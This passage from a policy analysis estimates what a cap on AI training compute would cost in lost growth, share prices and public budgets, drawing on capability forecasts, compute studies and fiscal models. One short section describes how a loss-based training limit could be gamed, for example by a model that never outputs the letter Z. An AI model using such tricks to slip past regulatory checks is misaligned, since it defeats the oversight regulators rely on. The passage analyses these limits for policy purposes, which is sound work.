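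Nobody has measured how much future growth depends on larger training runs. Charlie_Guthmann suggests a more precise version of the question. Suppose everyone could download today's best models, and each team could use about a hundredth of the original training compute each year to update them. How much of AI's benefit would people lose per year compared with unrestricted development? MIRI's agreement would be stricter, since its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is a ten-thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP used for the leading models.

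### What could continue under a ceiling

The simplest source of further gains is wider use, since most firms still use AI lightly. But once every firm that can profit from the existing models uses them fully, further growth has to come from somewhere else. Growth therefore probably depends little on larger training runs in the first year or two of a ceiling, and more after ten years.

Developers could also improve the software around a model without changing the model itself. A language model alone only produces text, but other programs can let it search a company's records, run the code it has written and try again when a test fails. This software helps most where a computer can check the result, and much less where the model itself has to evaluate a plan.

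Inference would probably keep getting cheaper too, though more slowly under MIRI's limits on research. Cheaper inference brings in new customers and lets existing ones pay for more attempts at a hard problem.

The last source of growth is the post-training that the ceiling still permits. At MIRI's prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000. That is enough compute to adapt a model to a company's documents or to a narrow task, but far too little to repeat the largest reinforcement learning runs.

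### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects AI capabilities if AI companies' compute keeps growing but more slowly. That is milder than a ceiling, but the paper is the closest thing to a forecast of what a ceiling would do to capabilities. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

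Their model has two equations:

Time horizon = F(A × C)

Growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. In the second equation, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so researchers need ever more experimental compute to maintain the same rate of progress. Lengthening the time horizon therefore depends on compute, whether through larger training runs or better algorithms. Since time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law and that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizon.

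To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family use nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line as compute increased about 10,000-fold. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and tests. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The researchers do not consider evidence from only two families decisive.

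OpenAI projects that the growth of its compute will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that can do them with 80 per cent reliability arrive seven years later than they would if the past trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait for them falls in the period of slower growth.

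The same equations roughly imply that time horizon would double about every fourteen months, instead of every seven, if a ceiling stopped the growth of training compute but experiments kept expanding. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year (a doubling every seven months). Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute and algorithms have therefore each contributed about half of the growth in time horizon.

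That calculation assumes a ceiling set at the frontier. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, new models would start far behind existing models. On the same figures, a thousandfold cut in training compute shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 29, and new models would need about five and a half years to catch up. Until then, most gains in what AI can do would have to come from getting more out of existing models.

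The forecast assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips. If existing models can do much of the research themselves, algorithms could improve quickly even under a ceiling, and growth would depend less on larger training runs than these figures imply. MIRI's limits on research would increase that dependence.

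### How much compute new methods need

Researchers have found many important methods with very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose those models because they were among the best open ones and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper reported.

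Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing a main calculation in the transformer, took about 6 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time.

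A cap at GPT-2's level would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap limiting researchers to eight H100 chips. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's agreement would monitor, so a ceiling without effective limits on research would leave a good deal of room for new methods.

However, newer innovations need more compute. Among those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, by 2028. It would reach 10^25 about two and a half years later. A ceiling applies to each training run, whereas Barnett's totals add up all the experiments in a paper, so researchers could often stay under the limit by doing several smaller runs. Still, the trend is another reason to expect training dependence to rise over time.

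The study probably understates how much compute research takes, because papers seldom report failed experiments, and later researchers may need much larger runs to confirm that a method works at scale. It also covers only published methods for pre-training. On the other hand, researchers had plenty of compute in the past and may have used more than they needed. With little compute, they would plan their experiments more carefully and look for different ideas.

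### Diminishing returns to compute

Developers with small budgets may catch up even without new methods of their own, because larger training runs bring smaller and smaller improvements. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, makes this argument, which a 2026 research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises. The paper compares a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The bigger spender's lead, measured by their models' loss, grows at first and then shrinks.

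To see why in a simplified case, suppose better algorithms double effective compute every eight months and better chips double it every two years. The small developer's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the large developer's about 14-fold. Suppose also that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute and the exponent is illustrative.

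| Years | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

By year ten, the large developer has removed nearly all the loss that it can, and the small one is catching up.

A developer under a ceiling would be worse off than the small developer in this comparison, because a fixed budget buys more FLOP every year as chips improve, while a ceiling set in FLOP stays the same. Only better algorithms would help the capped developer, and MIRI's agreement restricts those too.

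A small gap in loss might also be worth a lot of money. OpenAI's loss on its main test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Over that drop of about 0.23, AI went from a chatbot that often failed at school algebra to a system that could do original research. Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't imply that the economic value of further training diminishes too. The MIT researchers are unsure whether their results would hold for models trained on synthetic data, which might learn skills that no human has.

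Some commercial evidence suggests that AI companies don't need the very largest runs for most of their products. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models therefore used less than 100 times a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and less than 10 times a ceiling of 10^25. But "most" could exclude the strongest model, and smaller models may still depend on larger runs if they were trained on the output of bigger models that customers never see.

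### Why pre-training compute is an incomplete measure

Regulators had good reasons to focus on pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes did equally well on various tasks if they had the same pre-training loss, data and basic design. Compute predicted that loss, so it also helped predict performance.

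Reinforcement learning has weakened the second link. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most of its capability measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at the time, so the effects are hard to separate. One measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions.

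OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about this problem in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pre-training losses and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some figures from his reply, which use Anthropic's own capability index.

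| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so pre-training can't explain why o1 is so much stronger. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. His objection has less force against MIRI's ceiling, which limits post-training separately. A developer could not legally use more than 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning. If the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* is right, that amount might not improve a model much.

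Pre-training looks more important in some periods than in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from post-training and reasoning. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Someone judging from the earlier years might conclude that larger pre-training runs hardly mattered, and might be wrong about the following decade.

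Better algorithms and data also reduce loss, so a falling loss does not prove that developers needed larger runs. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. The data can't show how much of the fall would have happened under a ceiling, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

A ceiling on FLOP effectively rises over time, because better methods let developers reach a lower loss with the same compute. A limit on loss would not rise in this way, since it would apply however little compute developers used. It would be harder to enforce, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, a model that splits it into 100 pieces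 has a loss of 1.2 per piece, and one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 0.8. Regulators could adjust for this fairly easily.

Deliberate cheating would be a bigger problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words that occur in the test. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

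The three of them support a loss limit anyway, as part of a broader set of rules. They also think developers may already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pre-trained models through post-training alone. If so, a limit on pre-training would cost the economy less than its opponents fear, but it would also provide less safety. The same is true of a FLOP ceiling that doesn't restrict post-training. If growth depends little on larger training runs, such a ceiling costs little, largely because developers can get the same capabilities, including any dangerous ones, in other ways.

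### Moving compute from research to customers

In November 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project proposed limiting how much of its compute a company can use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap this share at 15 per cent from January 2027. Companies would use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. They would record what every chip was doing and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check.

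The proposal gives an example of how one company might change its allocation. The example is slightly looser than the 15 per cent cap, and its percentages are rounded.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
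| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's compute leaves it with less than a quarter of its previous research compute. If research compute then grows at OpenAI's past rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the company needs about 15 months to return to its earlier level. The calculation ignores the effect of lost experiments on later progress and assumes that total compute keeps growing as fast as before.

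The economic effects would be quite different from those of a ceiling. Customers in the example would immediately get about 2.7 times as much compute, which would make AI cheaper or let models spend longer on each problem. The economy would get more use out of existing models now but give up better models later. Companies currently choose the opposite, presumably because they expect research to earn them more, so the cap would probably reduce their long-run profits. In Sytsma's median simulation, delaying the takeoff by a year cost about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. Customers' extra use of AI in the meantime would offset some of that loss, but each extra unit would be worth less than the ones they already buy.

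The cap wouldn't limit the size of any single run, so a company could put its entire research allowance into one very large model. In that sense, the future value of AI depends less on forbidden runs under this cap than under MIRI's ceiling. The allowance would also grow with the number of chips, because it is set at 15 per cent of the total.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They also say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. Auditing would be difficult, because the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. An alternative is to let developers train what they like but make them do their AI research with models at least several months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the compute cap about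 as good as this delay or slightly better. A delay that applied only to the developers' own research would have an economic advantage, since customers could use each new model as soon as it was ready.

### An illustration with the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Translating growth's dependence on larger training runs into lost GDP requires forecasts of the economy with more and less capable AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, provides three scenarios. Their TFP increases are given above, but the paper also gives figures for GDP, wages and employment.

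The model divides the economy's work into individual instances of tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Firms assign each instance to a person or to capital, which includes AI, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Workers are in either cognitive occupations, such as management, professional and office jobs, or other occupations, which AI doesn't directly affect. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and some become unemployed for a time.

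A scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The model then compares the resulting economy with one that has no AI.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Comparable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Slightly above Acemoglu's |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Banks and consultancies in 2023 |
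| Extreme | 32% higher | Studies of AI that matches people at most work |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, which aren't strong evidence of what will happen.

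The following calculation is only an illustration, because the paper does not model a ceiling. Suppose existing models are enough for the modest scenario, and that without a ceiling the economy would have reached one of the others. Some of the additional gain needs training runs above the ceiling, and that share is D:

Loss of GDP = D × (gain without a ceiling − gain in the modest scenario)

The gap is 6.7 percentage points for the substantial scenario (8.3 − 1.6) and 30.4 for the extreme one (32 − 1.6). The table gives the loss in 2030 as a percentage of what GDP would have been without AI.

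| Training dependence (D) | If AI would have been substantial | If AI would have been extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| 80% | 5.4% | 24.3% |

These are annual losses in 2030, not reductions in the growth rate. The losses in the middle row are 3.1 and 11.5 per cent of the size the economy would have reached without a ceiling.

The choices of scenario and D probably aren't independent, because both depend on how powerful AI will become. An economy in which AI does half of all cognitive work needs much more capable models than one in which it does a little, so D is probably higher in the extreme scenario. Someone might reasonably pair a D of 25 per cent with the substantial scenario and 80 per cent with the extreme one, which gives losses of 1.7 and 24.3 per cent.

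The same method gives the benefit of raising the ceiling tenfold. If the higher ceiling reduced training dependence from 50 to 40 per cent, GDP in 2030 would be 0.7 points higher in the substantial case and 3 points higher in the extreme one. No study supports a reduction of exactly ten points. If the higher ceiling still ruled out every model that could take over new kinds of work, the reduction might be close to zero.

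Because the scenarios stop in 2030, they understate the losses from a permanent ceiling. Almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so it has only a few years to build up. The model also leaves out robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed up further automation, and Korinek and colleagues regard its small gains from innovation as a likely lower bound. However, a ceiling that took effect in 2029 could have little effect on GDP in 2030, because developers would already have trained most of the AI models in use.

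A loss of GDP also doesn't make everyone poorer. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 per cent higher. A ceiling that prevented this scenario would protect many accountants and programmers from a large fall in income, but electricians and builders would miss out on a large pay rise.

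## What a halt would do to markets, investment and public budgets

A ceiling could hurt an economy in two ways. When governments announced it, share prices would fall and some companies would cancel orders, which could put people out of work within months. Over the following decades, the economy would also miss the productivity gains the forbidden models would have brought. One loss can be large and the other small. If the forbidden models would have been useless, a ceiling might cause a slump and then do no further economic harm. If they would have transformed the economy in the 2030s but investors hadn't expected this, markets would barely react and the eventual loss would be enormous.

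Governments can do much more about a slump than about lost productivity. *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, by Bivens, proposes meeting a sudden reversal in AI spending with the standard response to a recession, in which central banks cut interest rates and governments support demand. These measures put people back to work, but they can't make up for the productivity lost when a ceiling prevents models from being trained.

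### How much of US growth comes from building data centres

The size of the slump depends partly on how much the economy relies on AI investment. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution in 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, thinks the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centres.

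Imports explain much of the disagreement. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 million on servers for a data centre in Virginia, and $90 million of that goes to factories in Asia, statisticians add $100 million for investment and subtract $90 million for imports, so GDP rises by $10 million.

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve made this correction for the whole country. They added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Trade statistics don't show whether a business or a household bought an imported computer, so the researchers counted only a share of these imports, based on the split between capital goods and consumer goods in overall trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised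 growth.

| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI investment supplied about a third of the 2.1 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, imports had offset most of its contribution, so a figure for a single quarter can mislead.

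Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, shows that the answer depends on what is counted. The broadest measure of technology investment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments, accounted for 50 per cent of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 per cent, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36 per cent. Knightley suspects even this is slightly too high, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and estimates about a third. Capital Economics, a consultancy, also estimates about a third for the past year.

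People often say that AI accounts for half of US growth. Knightley's broadest measure supports this, but only before subtracting imports. A Bloomberg Economics estimate reproduced in Advisor Perspectives (2025) subtracts imports and puts AI's net contribution at around 1 percentage point in the first half of 2025. That was more than half of the economy's annual growth rate of about 1.6 per cent, partly because the rest of the economy was weak.

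None of these shares shows what would have happened without the investment. The builders and electricians who work on data centres would mostly have worked on something else, and interest rates would have been lower. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, tries to allow for this with FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026, but about 1 percentage point of that was imported equipment. In the simulation, the build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

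In 2025, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year. The two results are compatible, since the earlier one was an accounting share that did not subtract imports. His simulation is much better suited to estimating the cost of a ceiling, because it compares two paths for the whole economy. It also excludes productivity gains from AI, so it isolates the short-run effect of the spending.

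### If the spending stopped

The AI boom adds about as much to GDP through share prices as through construction. When share prices rise, shareholders spend some of the gain. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which implies that the boom in shares generates extra spending worth about 0.44 per cent of GDP. In Furman's simulation, including the rise in share prices doubles the AI boom's effect on GDP from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

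The FRB/US model is roughly symmetric, so a collapse would have about the same effects as the boom, but in reverse and faster. If the data centre boom ended and the AI gains in share prices disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Growth that would have been 2 per cent would be 1.5 per cent in the first year, which would be unpleasant but not a recession.

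Capital Economics also expects a small effect on the United States. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown points out that data centres take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish the ones they had started. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, so they would have fewer to dismiss. Imports reduced the boom's benefit to the United States and would also reduce its losses. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more, because they make much of the equipment.

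Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that GDP growth would be around two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, which would take a fall in the S&P 500 of about 7 per cent between June and December. A larger fall in share prices would do more damage.

Analysts at the US Treasury are more worried about the financial system. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* describes a draft that compares the AI market with the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. AI companies are mostly more profitable than the dotcoms were and have healthier balance sheets, so the analysts expect a less immediate crash. But they are also more entrenched in the economy, closely tied to one another and heavily reliant on private lenders. Fewer ordinary savers have invested in them, so more of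 the losses would fall on large institutions. The analysts expect that if the boom failed, companies would cut back and the economy would grow more slowly, which would affect banks, hedge funds, chipmakers and utilities. A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the findings as unvetted and not the department's view.

Abroad, the Bank of England has raised concerns about overvalued AI firms, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 that weaker AI investment or profits could hurt assets linked to the sector.

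These warnings are about a bust, in which investors discover that AI earns less than they hoped. A ceiling would differ from a bust because customers would still want the existing models. This supports Capital Economics' argument, which depends on demand for AI services staying firm. Companies could also use their training chips to serve those customers. Suppose half of all AI computing goes to training and research, as Korinek and McKelvey assume, and a ceiling freed that half. If customers' use kept growing about 3.1-fold a year, as physical computing power did in 2025, it would fill the spare chips in seven months. Demand would probably grow more slowly without better models, so the glut could last much longer, and chipmakers would lose orders in the meantime.

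Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028 even without a ceiling. If a ceiling began in 2028, people would probably blame it for a fall in investment that was coming anyway.

### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor, published a model in May 2026 of what a pause would do to share prices. He was worried about his own investments and wanted to predict how much opposition a pause would face. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. The threshold roughly corresponds to the best AI released in 2026, so it is far looser than MIRI's ceiling. McCluskey makes these assumptions:

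- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would.
- Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, though cheaper computing leads customers to use existing models more.
- After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.
- Without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30 per cent a year by 2040.
- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 per cent with a pause, compared with 11 per cent without one.

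His central estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, would fall 27.8 per cent immediately. The model divides the market as follows.

| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
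| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Everything else | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **$72 trillion** | **27.8%** | **17.6%** |

The immediate loss is $20 trillion. About $7 trillion of that comes back within a year, because McCluskey assumes markets overreact at first as frightened investors sell and lenders demand repayment. Companies outside AI recover almost completely. The lower interest rate should help them, because a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $35 today at a rate of 11 per cent and $51 at 7 per cent.

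McCluskey changed his main assumptions one at a time to see how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 responded.

| Assumption (mild / central / severe) | Mild | Central | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dependence (25% / 50% / 80%) | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| AI's importance to growth (0.4 / 0.7 / 0.95) | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Progress after the pause (75% / 50% / 30% of the unrestricted rate) | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
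| Annual growth in computing (40% / 63% slowing to 40% / 80%) | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Length of the pause (1 / 2 / 4 years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

When he varied training dependence and AI's importance together, the fall ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent. His model has no variable for FLOP, but these results give a rough idea of what raising a ceiling might be worth to shareholders. If a tenfold rise reduced training dependence from 50 to 40 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, interpolating between his figures suggests that the fall would be about 2 percentage points smaller, or $1.6 trillion.

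The last row of the table shows that making the pause four times as long deepens the fall by only about 2 percentage points, so the two-year delay itself can't be investors' main worry. Part of the explanation is the regulation that follows the pause. Without a pause, the model projects that AI revenue will grow from $350 billion in 2025 to about $201 trillion in 2040, which is more than the whole world economy produces now. A delay of exactly two years would leave 2040 revenue at the no-pause 2038 level of $101 trillion, but the model projects only $26 trillion because AI keeps improving more slowly long after the pause ends. A short ceiling that governments reliably lifted should therefore hurt share prices less than McCluskey estimates, provided investors trusted governments to lift it.

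The assumption of 30 per cent growth is also hard to test. McCluskey presents it mainly as a guess about what markets will believe in 2028, and he assumes that share prices before the pause would not be a bubble. A pause can destroy only the value investors have already priced in. If they expected growth of 4 to 5 per cent, the baseline Moll and Imas suggest, AI shares would presumably be cheaper before the pause and fall less. His sensitivity tables include no case with growth that low, so the range from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent understates the uncertainty.

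The model puts the present value of lost AI revenue at $112 trillion and the "implied" loss in the AI sector's market value at about $840 trillion, which shows how extreme its revenue forecasts are. The companies in the table can't lose more than the $72 trillion they are worth in total before the pause. The estimated falls in share prices must therefore come from another part of the model, and the $840 trillion figure is best ignored.

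Even if the 27.8 per cent figure is right, it applies to share prices, not output. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect companies to earn, perhaps decades ahead, so a company's shares can halve in a day while its staff produce as much as before. At Knightley's 1.5 cents per dollar, the $20 trillion loss would cut household spending by about $300 billion, or roughly 0.9 per cent of current US GDP. This estimate assumes that US households own all the shares, although foreigners own some, and it leaves out cancelled investment and any bank failures. It suggests a larger shock than Furman's reversal, and a mild recession seems possible, but output would fall by far less than a quarter.

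Share prices can also understate the loss. If a new model would have let hospitals treat patients better at the same price, most of the benefit would have gone to the patients. Shareholders would lose only the profit, so a small fall in the market wouldn't prove that a ceiling did little economic harm.

### How a budget office would cost a ceiling

Finance ministries care about growth because it pays for public services. To estimate how a policy would affect public finances, they usually start from a baseline, a forecast of the economy and the budget under existing laws. They then change an assumption, such as productivity growth, and work out the effect on incomes, tax revenue, spending, interest rates and debt. Britain's Treasury relies on the independent Office for Budget Responsibility for its official forecasts. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does similar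 work for Congress.

CBO (2026) projects a deficit of 5.8 per cent of GDP this year and 6.7 per cent in 2036, by which time federal debt would have risen from 101 to 120 per cent of GDP. The baseline already includes some benefit from AI, which adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth according to AEI, a think tank. Because that assumption is cautious, any estimate made against this baseline will show a low cost for a ceiling.

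CBO's rules of thumb, which show how the budget changes if one part of the forecast is wrong, could provide a quick, official-looking estimate. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* considers four scenarios for 2027 to 2036, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to the total deficit of $24.4 trillion. A CBO workbook lets people change the same kinds of variable, which are productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation. In the 2024 edition, the productivity scenario lowered growth by 0.1 points a year. If the latest edition uses the same step, removing all of CBO's AI gain would increase the ten-year deficit by between 0.7 and 1.6 per cent. Slower productivity growth is the closest CBO scenario to a ceiling, though it doesn't specify the cause of the slowdown.

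If growth were 0.1 percentage points lower every year, the economy would be about 1 per cent smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. CBO's projections imply GDP of roughly $46 trillion in 2036, so lost output that year would be about $460 billion. CBO projects federal revenue of 17.8 per cent of GDP that year, so the government would lose about $82 billion.

CBO's cost estimate for a bill imposing a ceiling might be far smaller even than this. Its conventional estimates leave out how a law changes the size of the economy and how that change affects the budget, as CBO (2026) explains in a paper on the 2025 tax and spending law. A conventional estimate for a ceiling might therefore consist mostly of the cost of inspectors. It would include the lost growth only if CBO also estimated the wider economic effects, as it later did for the 2025 law.

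### Growth and the debt

The long-run effect on debt depends mainly on whether the economy grows faster than the debt does. If debt is measured as a share of GDP, then approximately

Change in debt = primary deficit + (r − g) × debt

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the real growth rate, and the primary deficit is what the government borrows apart from interest payments. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, a podcast episode, Rebecca Patterson uses a primary deficit of 2.6 per cent of GDP, an interest rate of 1.4 per cent and debt of about 100 per cent of GDP. For debt to stay level, growth then has to be 4 per cent, double its rate this year.

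The table applies those figures for ten years, starting from debt of 101 per cent of GDP.

| Annual growth | Debt after ten years (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 126% |
| 2.0% | 121% |
| 2.5% | 115% |
| 4.0% | 102% |

At 2 per cent growth, this simple formula comes very close to CBO's projection of 120 per cent. A ceiling that took half a percentage point off growth every year would add about 5 points to the debt. Debt rises in every row, though only slightly at 4 per cent growth, so a ceiling would worsen a problem the United States already has.

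Lower interest rates could offset some of the damage. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres, which raises the interest rates governments pay. In McCluskey's model, a pause lowers interest rates from 11 to 7 per cent. With debt at 100 per cent of GDP, that would save the government 4 per cent of GDP a year once old bonds had matured and been replaced, enough to offset the effect of 4 points less growth on the debt ratio. The government would still collect less tax from a smaller economy, and the formula leaves out that loss if the primary deficit is held at 2.6 per cent.

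A short slump would hit the budget sooner. Capital gains tax was the biggest source of extra federal revenue in the 1990s boom, so a sharp fall in AI shares could remove a lot of revenue within a year or two.

### The Brookings estimate

The most useful estimate of what AI could do for the US budget is the Brookings Institution's *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), which models a roughly once-in-a-generation productivity boom. Such a boom would reduce the annual deficit in 2036 by about 5 percentage points of GDP, to roughly 2 per cent. *AI could shave $2.2 trillion off the deficit* (Bove, 2026) gives the improvement in dollars. That figure is the reduction in a single year's deficit, not the total debt, since 5 per cent of a $46 trillion economy is about $2.3 trillion.

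Harris and colleagues then ask how an AI boom might differ from an ordinary one. They simulate a conventional boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that improves health, and a combination of all three. Five effects could take back more than half of the gain:

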